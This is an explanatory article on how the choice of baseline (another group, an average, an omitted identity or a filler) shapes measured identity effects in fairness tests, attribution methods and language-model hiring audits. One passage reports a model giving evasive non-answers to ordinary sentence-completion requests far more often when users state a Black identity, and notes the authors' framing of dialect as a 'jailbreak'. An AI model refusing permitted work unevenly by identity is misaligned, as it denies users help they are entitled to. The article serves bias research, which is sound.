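# Choosing the neutral baseline when explaining the effect of an identity attribute

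## What a baseline is and why an identity effect needs one

Machine-learning models help to decide who gets a job interview, a loan or a cheaper insurance policy. Researchers test whether those decisions depend on an identity attribute, meaning a social category such as gender, race, religion or age that the model's input states or signals. Every such test compares two outputs. One is the output for the person as described. The other is the output for a baseline: the input, value or internal state that the researcher has picked as the point of comparison. Write f for the model, x for the input with the identity in it and x′ for the baseline, and the effect of the identity is

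f(x) − f(x′).

"The effect of being a woman" specifies x but not the baseline, x′. The effect has no size until we specify both, just as "how far is Leeds?" has no answer without a starting point.

Explanations that have nothing to do with identity need a baseline too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, surveyed methods that divide credit for a prediction among the parts of the input, and concluded that all of them need a reference point, even when nobody states it. Common choices include an input of all zeros, the population mean, a random draw from the training data, and an altered version of the input, such as a blurred photograph or a paraphrased sentence. Most of the methods divide up f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so changing the baseline usually changes the total. Sundararajan,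 Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, trace the need for a baseline to the way people ordinarily assign blame, which is by implicitly comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. For example, someone who blames ice for a crash is imagining the same drive on a dry road.

In medicine, the control group serves as the baseline. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the major purpose of a control group is to separate the effects of the treatment from those of other factors, such as the natural course of the disease or the patient's expectations. The control group may receive a placebo, no treatment, a different dose, or a different active drug. A new painkiller can relieve pain better than a placebo but less well than aspirin. Readers can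 see that these results are consistent because researchers report what the control group received.

### One CV, four baselines

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to score CVs from 0 to 1. The model's input, called the prompt, consists of the company's instructions and the CV. The model scores one CV 0.62 when the prompt describes the applicant as a man, 0.58 when it describes the applicant as a woman, and 0.65 when it states no gender. With the meaningless placeholder "abc" in place of the gender, the score is 0.55. Nothing else in the prompt changes.

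| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Effect of "woman" (0.58) | Effect of "man" (0.62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same CV for a man | 0.62 | −0.04 | 0 |
| The average of the two groups | 0.60 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| No gender stated | 0.65 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| The placeholder "abc" | 0.55 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

All four subtractions in the "woman" column are correct, but they differ in sign. Someone who compares with the prompt that mentions no gender will report that the model marks women down by 0.07, while someone who compares with the placeholder will report that being a woman helps.

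One thing in the table does hold still. In every row the woman's figure is 0.04 below the man's, because the baseline cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other:

[f(woman) − f(x′)] − [f(man) − f(x′)] = f(woman) − f(man).

As long as both groups are compared with the same baseline, the choice of baseline changes how we describe the gap between them but not the gap itself. If the baseline is men, the gap is a penalty that falls only on women. If it is the average of the two groups, women lose exactly what men gain. If it is an application that doesn't mention gender, stating any gender hurts the applicant, and it hurts women more.

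Social scientists know this arithmetic from regression tables, where each coefficient for a category such as "female" or "Black" is a difference from an omitted reference category. Johfre and Freese (2021), in *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, point out that the choice of reference does not change the contrast between any two groups. They argue that it still matters because it makes some contrasts easy to read and leaves readers to work out the others. They also suspect that it leads readers to see the reference as normal. They reviewed several years of tables in two leading journals, *American Sociological Review* and *Demography*. Of the tables with a race variable, 92% used a reference that included white people, and of those with a gender variable, 76% used men. Half of the race tables and 79% of the gender tables did not list the reference. When a row was labelled only "female",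 Johfre and Freese had to assume that the comparison was with men.

The four rows of the hiring table each use a different kind of baseline. The first row uses another social group, men. A baseline that is a social group is called a reference group.

The second, 0.60, is the equally weighted average of two outputs, and no version of the CV received it. Averaging the inputs instead would mean feeding the model an applicant who is half of each gender. That is possible when gender is a column of zeros and ones in a spreadsheet, but Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) observe in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that such a value never occurs in the data.

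The third kind is an absence, where the prompt leaves the attribute out. This no-identity prompt is the usual candidate for "neutral". The fourth is a filler, which occupies the attribute's slot and is supposed to mean nothing. A filler keeps the structure of the prompt intact, which an absence may not, but it can have effects of its own. Unlike a placebo, which looks just like the drug to the patient, "abc" doesn't look like anything a real CV would contain, so the 0.55 may reflect a penalty for garbled text that is unrelated to gender.

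### Where fairness tests, Shapley values and activation patching need a baseline

The simplest fairness tests run a model twice and change one detail. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, language models rated identical résumés under different names that signaled gender. In this kind of test, called an identity swap, one identity replaces another while the rest of the input stays the same, so the baseline is another group. The gaps between groups can be large. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports racial and gender differences of up to 12% in interview rates once hiring prompts include realistic details such as a company's name and its description of its culture.

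*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) formalizes the group comparison. It defines a decision as fair to an individual when the decision would be the same if that person had belonged to a different demographic group. This condition must hold for every value the attribute can take, so each group serves as a baseline for the others and the definition needs no neutral identity.

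Other tests compare against a version that leaves the attribute out. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, wrote 65 scenarios in which a model must answer yes or no about a person, for instance on a loan or a promotion. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, plus a "blinded" version that gave neither attribute and used they/them pronouns. They measured the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Adding race and gender moved it up or down by an average of 1.34 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 3.85 for GPT-4.1. A shift of 1.34 multiplies or divides the odds of a yes by almost four, and a shift of 3.85 by about 47.

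These large numbers measure distances from the blinded answer, not differences between groups. If the answers to all eight versions of a scenario were equally far above the blinded answer, no group would fare worse than another. Christian and Mazor needed a separate regression to show that the answers were systematically more favourable to some groups.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the players who produced it. Chen and colleagues illustrate them with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Each employee's share is a weighted average of how much the profit rises when that person joins each possible group of colleagues. To explain a prediction, the input's features (age, gender, years of experience) replace the employees and the prediction replaces the profit. Most models can't run with a feature such as gender missing, so a baseline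 value has to stand in for it. Chen and colleagues warn that a neutral, uninformative value may not exist, which is one reason practitioners commonly average over many stand-ins drawn from a dataset.

Activation patching works inside the model. A language model first splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another until the model can predict the next token. An activation is the list of numbers that a component of the model produces for a given input.

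Patching an activation means overwriting it during one run with its value from another run and checking whether the output changes. In Lincroft and colleagues' example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the researcher copies in the right activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model outputs "Paris" instead, so that activation carried enough information to determine the city.

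The second run, the donor, supplies the baseline, which limits what the experiment can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress that a patch traces only the difference between the two prompts. Patching the Colosseum prompt from a donor prompt about the Louvre locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching it from an Italian translation of the same sentence locates the parts that handle the language.

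The same goes for identity. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) describes patching activations between prompts that differ in a single identity word. Some pairs compare two groups, such as White and Black, while others compare a group with the word "helpful", which served as a baseline identity. Patching between two races can detect differences in how the model responds to them, but it misses anything the model does the same way for both, including any response to the mere mention of race. A researcher can also skip the donor prompt and replace the activation with zeros or with its mean over a dataset, which are other forms of the filler and the average.

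### Why a missing gender is harder to build than a black image

In some fields it is easy to find a baseline that represents "nothing". Sundararajan and colleagues hold that most deep networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral, and for a network that recognises objects they name the black image. It shows no object, so the network's score for any given object is close to zero. Because f(x′) is then roughly zero, the shares of credit add up to roughly the prediction itself. A zero dose is an even better baseline, because a patient who takes no drug is still a complete and ordinary patient, whom a trial can recruit and observe, and who lacks only the thing under study.

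Even these baselines fail in some cases. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) examines integrated gradients, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. The method adds up the network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies the total by the difference between the pixel and its baseline value. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so it gets no credit, even if it belongs to a killer whale that the network has correctly recognised. The problem is worse in medical data. With a baseline of zero, the method gives no importance to a blood sugar of zero, which would kill the patient. For a set of skin-cancer images, *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the lesion itself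 would get no credit.

A baseline has to be an input the model can accept, so any value that stands for "missing" is also a value a real input might have. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes this general problem. It arises only occasionally with photographs, but it is almost unavoidable with gender, race and age, because every available value already describes somebody. An age of zero describes a newborn, and a zero in the gender column describes whichever gender the programmer happened to code as zero.

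An identity attribute such as race or sex has no untreated control group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, note that race, sex and national origin are exhaustive categories, in which everyone has some status. White applicants have a race and men have a sex, so neither group is untreated. Johfre and Freese similarly treat the control group of an experiment as the clearest case of a natural reference, and list sex and race under "no clear reference".

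Imagining one particular person without the attribute is no easier. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, discuss the claim that a woman called Nora would have got her loan had she not been Latina. To judge the claim, one must first say what race is and which facts about Nora stay fixed when her race changes. "Not Latina" doesn't specify whether she is white, Black or Asian, or whether she has the same surname and grew up in the same neighbourhood.

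A researcher can write a text that doesn't mention gender. The 0.65 in the hiring example is the score of such a text. The applicant still has a gender, which a first name or a women's football team further down the CV may reveal, and researchers have to test whether models treat the omission as neutral. The wording also needs care because an English text will eventually need a pronoun. Christian and Mazor's blinded scenarios use they/them, which some non-binary people also use for themselves.

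## Deciding which comparison the question calls for

The question usually determines the baseline, so it helps to settle the question first. In the hiring example, one CV had four different "effects of being a woman", and each is the right answer to some question. An employer who wants to know whether the model treats men and women alike should compare the woman's score with the man's. An applicant deciding whether to mention her gender should compare her score with the score of the same CV without it.

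| What someone wants to know | Baseline | Result for the woman's CV (0.58) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat women and men alike? | The other group (0.62) | 0.04 lower |
| Does stating a gender change the score? | No gender stated (0.65) | 0.07 lower |
| How do women stand against all applicants? | The average applicant (0.60 if half are men) | 0.02 lower |
| Does the model's output match the world? | Population statistics | Needs data from outside the model |

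Comparing with the other group tests for equal treatment, which counterfactual fairness formalizes. It misses any effect that is the same for both groups. If stating either gender lowered an applicant's score by 0.05, the two scores would match and the comparison wouldn't show the reduction.

Comparing against a CV with no gender on it reveals that disadvantage and gives a separate figure for each group. Such a CV is also the only one of the four baselines an applicant can choose, since she can leave her gender off but can't apply as the average candidate.

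The average depends on the proportions of men and women among the applicants. It is 0.60 when there are equal numbers of each. If 80% of the applicants are men, it rises to 0.612, so the woman's shortfall grows from 0.02 to 0.032 and the man's lead shrinks from 0.02 to 0.008, although the model hasn't changed. With two groups, each one's distance from the average is the gap between them multiplied by the other group's share, so the smaller group is always further from the average.

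Comparing a model's output with population statistics shows whether it describes the population accurately, which is a different question from whether it treats groups equally. In *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025) distinguish an ideal reference, a target that people set, such as equal treatment, from an empirical reference, which comes from observed data. A model can do well by one and badly by the other. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini names that signalled gender and asked it to make up profiles of the people. It made 99.8% of the men and 100% of the women politically liberal, which is almost perfectly equal treatment but a very poor picture of the population. They also caution that real-world figures may reflect existing inequities, which a model that matched them would reproduce.

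### Penalty or premium

People often describe a gap between two groups as a penalty for the group that does worse. The gap alone can't support that description. Suppose a researcher knows only that the man's CV scores 0.62 and the woman's 0.58. The model might be marking women down, marking men up, or doing some of each. Write f(anonymous) for the score of the same CV when the model doesn't know the gender. Then

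premium for men = f(man) − f(anonymous)

penalty for women = f(anonymous) − f(woman)

and the two add up to the gap, f(man) − f(woman) = 0.04. That is one equation with two unknowns, so any split is possible. Measuring f(anonymous) fixes the split. If it is 0.62, the whole gap is a penalty for women, and if it is 0.58, the whole gap is a premium for men. In the hiring example it is 0.65, so women pay a penalty of 0.07 and men have a "premium" of −0.03, which is a loss.

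The economist Gary Becker drew this distinction in 1957 but thought that data could not separate the two. Fershtman, Gneezy and Verboven (2002), in *Discrimination and Nepotism*, separated them by adding anonymous partners to a trust game, in which one student receives money and decides how much to send to a partner. The experimenters triple this amount, and the partner decides how much to return. Sending more indicates more trust.

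In Belgium, 302 students took part. Each sender had 2,000 Belgian francs, about $46, and learned that the partner attended a Flemish (Dutch-speaking) university, a Walloon (French-speaking) one, or simply another Belgian university. In Israel, senders at an ultra-orthodox Jewish college had 200 shekels, and the partner came from another ultra-orthodox college, a secular college, or an unnamed one. The average transfers were as follows.

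| Sender | To own group | To the other group | To an anonymous partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish (francs) | 1,009 | 536 | 1,050 |
| Walloon (francs) | 1,200 | 745 | 1,120 |
| Ultra-orthodox (shekels) | 133.2 | 94.1 | 95.0 |

Senders in both countries gave more to their own group, so the two countries look alike without the last column. But Belgian students treated an anonymous partner like one of their own and gave less only to the other group, which is a penalty. Ultra-orthodox students treated an anonymous partner like a secular one and gave more only to their own group, which is a premium.

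The difference matters in practice because a common remedy for discrimination is to hide people's group membership. If everyone is then treated like an anonymous partner, a Walloon partner of a Flemish student gets about twice as much as before. In the ultra-orthodox case, nobody gains, and an ultra-orthodox partner of an ultra-orthodox student gets about 30% less.

Senders may still guess which group an anonymous partner belongs to. Ultra-orthodox Jews made up only about 9% of Israel's population, so senders may have assumed that an unnamed partner was secular. Fershtman and colleagues therefore told another 28 senders that the partner had a 50% chance of being ultra-orthodox. These senders sent 99.6 shekels on average, still close to the amount for secular partners. A sender who went by the odds would have sent about 114, halfway between the amounts for the two groups, but with only 28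 senders the difference could be due to sampling error. Guessing is a harder way to explain the Flemish result, where the students sent 1,050 francs and the halfway point is about 770.

Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2012), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, tested the anonymous condition in real final exams rather than in a laboratory. They used exams at Maastricht University's business school, a Dutch school where about half the students were German. Invigilators left sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, asking those students to write only their ID number on the exam. Everyone else wrote their name as usual. The university had assigned desks by ID number, so the students in those rows were effectively a random sample. The data cover 1,495 exams from 25 courses, marked by 42 graders.

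Graders could guess a student's nationality and gender from the name. Students who shared the grader's nationality scored 0.165 standard deviations higher when their names were visible than when they were hidden, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. Students of a different nationality scored 0.028 higher with their names visible, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. Showing names therefore widened the gap between the two groups by 0.137, entirely through favouritism towards compatriots. A study with only named exams could easily have reported this gap as discrimination against foreigners. For gender, the premium for matching students was smaller, at 0.076 standard deviations, and neither effect was statistically significant at the 5% level.

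These conclusions depend on graders being neutral towards an exam without a name. Feld and colleagues considered whether graders might resent students who seemed to have forgotten to write their names, which would lower the anonymous scores and make favouritism look larger than it was. Four of the 33 graders who answered a survey admitted to annoyance, but leaving them out made the estimate of favouritism larger.

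The other possibility is that graders guess. Let e be the true premium for students who share the grader's nationality, x the true penalty for the others, and p the share of students who match. A grader who goes by the odds gives a nameless exam the average treatment, pe − (1 − p)x. The apparent premium for matching students is then

e − [pe − (1 − p)x] = (1 − p)(e + x),

and the apparent penalty for the others is p(e + x). Both contain only the sum e + x, which is the gap that a two-group study could already have measured. The anonymous condition has turned into another average of the two groups and can no longer separate penalty from premium.

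If all graders guessed this way, the apparent penalty divided by the apparent premium would equal p/(1 − p), which is positive. The measured ratio for nationality was slightly negative. Feld and colleagues call their test very strong evidence against perfectly rational guessing, although its p-value for nationality was 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A mix of guessing and neutral graders remains possible, but Feld and colleagues calculate that the favouritism stays statistically significant as long as no more than about half of the graders guess. For language models, researchers have to test separately whether leaving out an identity is neutral.

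Economists who split a wage gap into a part due to qualifications and a part due to unequal treatment must use one group's wages as the baseline. Feld and colleagues argue that if favouritism dominates in the labour market as it did in their Maastricht exams, the minority's wage is the better baseline, because favouritism has already raised the majority's wage. If both favouritism and discrimination are present, the right baseline is a weighted average of the two groups' wages.

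### An audit of 29 models

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, May 2026) reports how 29 language models chose between job applicants in 177 US occupations. Each prompt contained two invented CVs, and the model chose one by answering "1" or "2". Every CV stated the applicant's gender, race (Black or White) and whether the applicant reported a disability. The paired candidates also differed in education, experience and skills, so the researchers ran a regression on 70,800 choices per model to estimate how much each attribute affected the choice.

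They express each effect as a ratio to the group that hasn't historically been marginalised. Among the 20 models with extra training to follow instructions and human preferences, women were 13% more likely to win than otherwise identical men, Black applicants 8% more likely than White ones, and disabled applicants 6% less likely than those without a disability. A 13% advantage means that a model choosing between a woman and an otherwise identical man picks the woman about 53 times in 100.

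Percentages like these depend on the reference group. With women as the reference, the same estimate becomes "men are 11% less likely to win". The logarithm of the ratio avoids this asymmetry, since switching the reference changes only its sign, from +0.119 to −0.119. Wang, Shen and Thaler ran their regressions on the log scale.

The audit is good evidence that the stated identities affect the models' choices, and of the direction of the effect. All 20 instruction-tuned models favoured women. The ratios can also be compared with those from field experiments in which researchers send employers fictitious applications, since both compare one group with another. In those experiments, employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses than White ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than non-disabled ones.

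But the audit can't show whether being female helps a candidate or being male hurts one, because no CV left gender out. The models also had to pick one of two candidates, so every win for a woman over a man is also a loss for the man. The regression uses only the differences between the candidates in a pair, so anything that affects both equally cancels out. It therefore gives a single estimate, which can be described as either a female advantage or a male disadvantage.

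The same limit applies to the finding in the title. The researchers compared models before and after the extra training known as alignment, and found that the female advantage rose from under 3% to about 13%. The models before alignment are a sound baseline for measuring how the training changed the gap, but this comparison doesn't show whether the training made the models more favourable to women or less favourable to men.

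It would help to add CVs that omit the line about gender and have them compete against CVs that include it. The gap would be a penalty for men if the CV without a gender beat the man's and tied with the woman's, and a premium for women if it tied with the man's and lost to the woman's.

### Labels, names and dialects

The audit stated each identity outright. Real inputs often signal it through a name or a way of writing instead, and a model may respond quite differently to those signals. Command R+, one of the models Wang, Brignac and colleagues tested, made 70% of the men and 18% of the women politically conservative when the prompt labelled them as male or female. When only a name signalled gender, the figures were 24.6% and 4.4%, so the gap shrank from 52 percentage points to about 20. A claim about "the effect of gender" therefore needs to specify the signal as well as the baseline, and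 the natural way to leave gender out of the input depends on the signal.

A label is the easiest identity cue to remove, because "a Black applicant" can become "an applicant" with little other change. But removing a label isn't always the same as replacing it with another. The audit compared people who reported a disability with people who reported having none, whereas most real CVs don't mention disability.

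Removing a name is harder because people normally have one. A researcher can substitute initials or an ID number, as in the Maastricht exams, but this removes every attribute the name signals, not just the one being studied. Vedula, Anghan and colleagues list further problems in *ImplicitBBQ*. Jean is a woman's name in English and a man's in French. Sameer suggests a Hindu in some South Asian communities and a Muslim in others. No names reliably signal age or poverty, and two lists of names for the same group can lead to different conclusions about a model.

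Vedula and colleagues used cultural cues instead, such as "Person A prays namaz", the Muslim daily prayer. They showed 140 candidate cues to students and kept the 64 on which the students largely agreed. None of the 64 was a cue for race. They then asked 11 models questions that the text didn't answer, such as which of two people was the criminal. The models should have said that the text didn't contain the answer. In the models with publicly available weights, the measured bias was over six times as high with cues as with explicit labels, because stereotyped answers were much more common.

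The paper uses two baselines for these cues. One removes the sentence containing the cue. The other replaces it with a sentence unrelated to identity, such as "Person A has a blue pen". This placebo attribute shows how much of the effect comes from adding any sentence at all. Neither baseline makes a cue equivalent to a label, though, because a cue such as praying five times a day describes an observant Muslim, while the label "Muslim" also covers many people who are not observant.

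Every sentence is in some variety of a language, so no prompt can be free of dialect. Researchers usually use the standard variety as the baseline, which means they are comparing one group of speakers with another. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) show how much the choice of baseline affects the results. They asked two models to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia. Some prompts opened with a profile, such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no profile but put the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The control was a plain request in Standard American English.

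Only one of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, ever failed to complete a sentence by the researchers' test for refusals. It seldom refused outright. Nearly always it was evasive, for instance by asking for the full prompt. These are the counts of evasive answers that Haq and Saldías report:

| Prompt | Evasive answers |
|---|---|
| Profile stating that the user is Black | 630 |
| Request in AAVE, no profile | 116 |
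| Request in Standard American English, no profile | 95 |
| Request in Singlish, no profile | 16 |

The natural baseline for a request in AAVE is the same request in another variety of English. AAVE brought 116 evasions, slightly more than the 95 for Standard American English, and only Singlish brought fewer than 95. Haq and Saldías describe dialect as a "jailbreak", meaning a way around a model's safety training. AAVE looks like one if the baseline is the 630 evasions for a stated Black identity.

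The figure of 630 also needs a different baseline. The profile added a gender, a job and a plea for help along with the word "Black", and the control had none of these. Profiles of White and Singaporean users together drew 848 evasive answers, far more than two sets of control prompts would have, so much of the increase seems to come from having a profile at all. A better comparison for race is between profiles that differ only in that word. Haq and Saldías estimate that "Black" raised the probability of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points over "White" in that comparison. Measuring the effect of mentioning race would also require the same profile with the word deleted, which they didn't test.

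Their control also served as the "implicit White" condition. This assumes that a user who gives no clue about race and writes standard English is White, or at least that the model will treat them as White.

### Which group readers try to explain

Psychologists have studied that habit of treating one group as the default. In *Gender gaps*, Miller, Taylor and Buck (1991) asked people to explain supposed differences between men and women. The explanations focused on women when the difference was among voters or college professors, but on men when it was among elementary school teachers. Miller and colleagues had predicted this. People take the typical member of a category as the norm and look for the cause of a difference in whoever departs from it, and they usually picture an elementary school teacher as a woman.

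Later experiments found a similar pattern for race. In one, American students read about a poll in which 84% of one racial group and 44% of another trusted their local police. Half read that Black Americans were the more trusting group, and half read that White Americans were. Across both versions, their explanations of the gap contained an average of 0.78 references to traits of Black Americans and 0.23 to traits of White Americans. In a 2024 experiment on a different topic, with equal numbers of Black and White participants, both groups focused on Black Americans.

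The habit can change, because people also look for causes in whichever group has the more surprising result. When Irish and British students explained differences in drinking or eating fatty food, they focused on whichever nationality consumed too much.

These experiments varied which group was typical or surprising, not which group a researcher had used as the baseline. They don't prove that the reference group in a table has a similar effect, as Johfre and Freese suspect, but they make it plausible. Readers will probably ask why the model favors women if they are told that women are 13% more likely to be hired, and why it disfavors men if they are told that men are 11% less likely.

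The choice of baseline can also affect how researchers interpret their results. To see how the models represent identity internally, Wang, Shen and Thaler started with two candidates who were both White, male and non-disabled, then changed one attribute of one candidate and recorded how the activations shifted. Any shift then looks like the model's response to women, Black people or disabled people. Changing a woman into a man instead would give the same numbers with the opposite sign, and the shift would look like a response to men.

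## Swapping or removing identity in fairness tests

A test for equal treatment can do without a neutral identity. One such test is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues write as

P(Ŷ(a, U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′, U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the identity attribute, a is the person's actual group, X is everything else recorded about the person, and U is the unrecorded causes that A doesn't influence. Ŷ(a′, U) is the prediction the person would have received as a member of group a′. A model is counterfactually fair if the two sides are equal for every person, every possible prediction y and every group a′.

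Computing the right-hand side requires a causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. The researcher infers U from the person's record, changes the group to a′, and recalculates everything that depends on the group, including the prediction.

Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver's liking for red is X = A + U, where U is aggressiveness and A is 1 for that race and 0 for everyone else. A driver with A = 1 and X = 3 has U = 2, and so would have X = 2 in the other group. An insurer that ignores race and charges 100X would charge this driver 300 now but 200 in the other group, which is unfair. An insurer that takes race into account by charging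 100(X − A) would charge 200 in both cases.

The definition only requires the two sides to be equal, so it doesn't matter which group comes first. The baseline matters when the sides differ and someone wants to measure or explain the difference. With eight groups, each can be compared with seven others. Even with only two groups, a researcher needs a baseline to split the gap into a part that comes directly from gender and a part that comes through something else, such as work history.

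### Swap, delete or blank out

Most tests of language models are simpler than the full definition. They edit the words that state the identity and leave the rest of the text alone, so anything gender has done to the rest of a CV stays in place. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call a model fair in this narrower sense if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε

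for every text x and every x′ made from it by swapping one identity word for another, where ε is a tolerance. Because they change a word rather than a person, they avoid the dispute over whether race can be a cause.

Swapping is one of three common edits:

| Edit to "a gay man" | What it tests | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Swap: "a straight man" | Whether the model treats the two groups alike | Any effect the groups share |
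| Delete: "a man" | Whether stating the identity changes the output | What the model assumes when the text states none |
| Put a blank token in place of "gay" | Whether it matters which identity the text states | Any effect of the token itself |

Garg and colleagues worked with classifiers that score online comments from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). Their original classifier had learned to treat some identity words as signs of abuse, and they retrained it in several ways. One method, which they call blindness, replaces every identity word on a list with the same blank token. Another, logit pairing, keeps the words but adds a penalty during training when a comment and its swapped version get different scores. These are the scores for five harmless sentences:

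| Sentence | Original | Blindness | Logit pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people are gay | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are straight | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Jewish | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Some people are Muslim | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Some people are Christian | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

A swap test on the first four sentences finds a serious problem in the original classifier but none in the blind one, which scores all four at 0.61. That score is above the 0.5 threshold at which Garg and colleagues count a comment as toxic, so the blind classifier flags all four sentences, while the original flags only the first. A swap test can't detect these extra flags, but a comparison with a harmless sentence that mentions no identity would.

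The blank token isn't neutral either, and it scored 0.54 on its own. In training it replaced every word on the list, including words such as "gay" that appear relatively often in toxic comments, so it probably works as an average over identities rather than the absence of one. To a model that never trained with it, such a token is an odd string, like the "abc" in the hiring example.

The blind classifier probably performs close to its worst on these short sentences. On real comments that mention an identity, the methods that narrowed the gaps between groups also correctly recognised more harmless comments but caught fewer toxic ones.

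The word "Christian" wasn't on the list, so the blind classifier still received it as an ordinary word, and the gap between "Jewish" and "Christian" grew from 0.24 to 0.45. Across the 12 identity words that Garg and colleagues had kept off the list, the average gap on short, harmless comments was 0.090 with blindness and 0.091 without it. Swapping also depends on a list. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) use both swaps and blanking to produce extra training examples, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how good and complete the pairs of identity words are.

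Some swaps change more than the identity. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" isn't, so a good classifier should score them differently. Other sentences need more than one change, as when "Christians go to church" becomes "Jews go to temple". Garg and colleagues compared a classifier that used logit pairing with the original classifier. The logit-pairing classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original caught, and caught 20 that the original missed. One author judged that a swap would have changed how toxic the comment was in 27 of the 83. A swap test would have counted the original classifier's correct answers on those 27 as unfairness.

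A developer can also leave gender out of the model's inputs altogether, rather than delete it from a single prompt. Kusner and colleagues call this fairness through unawareness. The insurer that ignored race and based its prices on customers' preference for red cars met this definition but was still unfair.

They also tried unawareness on records of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. One model predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and an entrance exam. The other, the unaware model, used only earlier grades and the exam. They then used a causal model to estimate what grades and exam scores each student would have had with a different race or sex, and ran the predictions again. Changing race shifted both models' predictions. The unaware model came closer to being fair, but race still affected its predictions through grades and exam scores. Changing sex made little difference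 to either model because the estimated effect of sex on grades and exam scores was weak.

Making the predictions counterfactually fair raised the typical error from 0.894 for the unaware model to 0.918 or 0.929, depending on the assumptions. The test also assumes that the causal model is true, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are in general impossible to test, even with experimental data.

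### Eight identities without a reference, and one reference person

An audit with more than two identities can compare every pair of groups or compare all the others with one group. Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, compared every pair. They wrote 30 requests for career advice and opened each with a line such as "I am a younger male immigrant professional". Each request had eight versions, one for every combination of younger or older, male or female, and US-born or immigrant. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B answered each version once, giving 240 answers per model.

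Neither model refused a request, so the researchers looked at how the answers were worded. Among other things, they measured how positive the answers sounded and counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps". These are GPT-4's average numbers of hedging words per 100 words:

| Stated identity | US-born | Immigrant |
|---|---|---|
| Older woman | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Older man | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Younger woman | 0.63 | 0.57 |
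| Younger man | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues report that GPT-4 hedges significantly more towards younger men. The significant comparisons they list are with older US-born women, who have the lowest figure in the table. If those women are the reference group, the other seven groups all receive extra hedging, but if younger immigrant men are the reference group, the other seven all receive less than normal. If the baseline is the average of the eight groups (0.575), younger US-born men are 0.155 above it and older US-born women are 0.175 below it. Every prompt included an identity, so the audit can't show whether GPT-4 adds hedges for younger men or removes them for older women.

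Older women and younger men also differ in two attributes, so the gap between them isn't the effect of either one alone. In the table, the average across gender and nationality is 0.675 for younger people and 0.475 for older people, a difference of 0.20. The average across age and nationality is about 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women, a difference of about 0.07. Most of the apparent effect of being a young man is therefore associated with being young.

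The differences may also be partly noise. The largest gap in hedging, 0.37, amounts to about half a word in a 150-word answer. Eight identities make 28 pairs, so testing both hedging and positive tone in two models takes 112 tests. If identity had no effect, we would still expect five or six of those tests to produce p-values below 0.05. The strongest hedging results had p-values of 0.012 and 0.033, uncorrected for the number of tests. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

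In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), an early audit of Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Tamkin and colleagues compared applicants with a single reference person, a white 60-year-old man. The audit covered high-stakes decisions such as eligibility for financing or housing. Its discrimination score measures how an applicant's chances of a favourable decision compare with that man's. A positive score means the applicant's chances are better than his, but they may still be worse than most people's.

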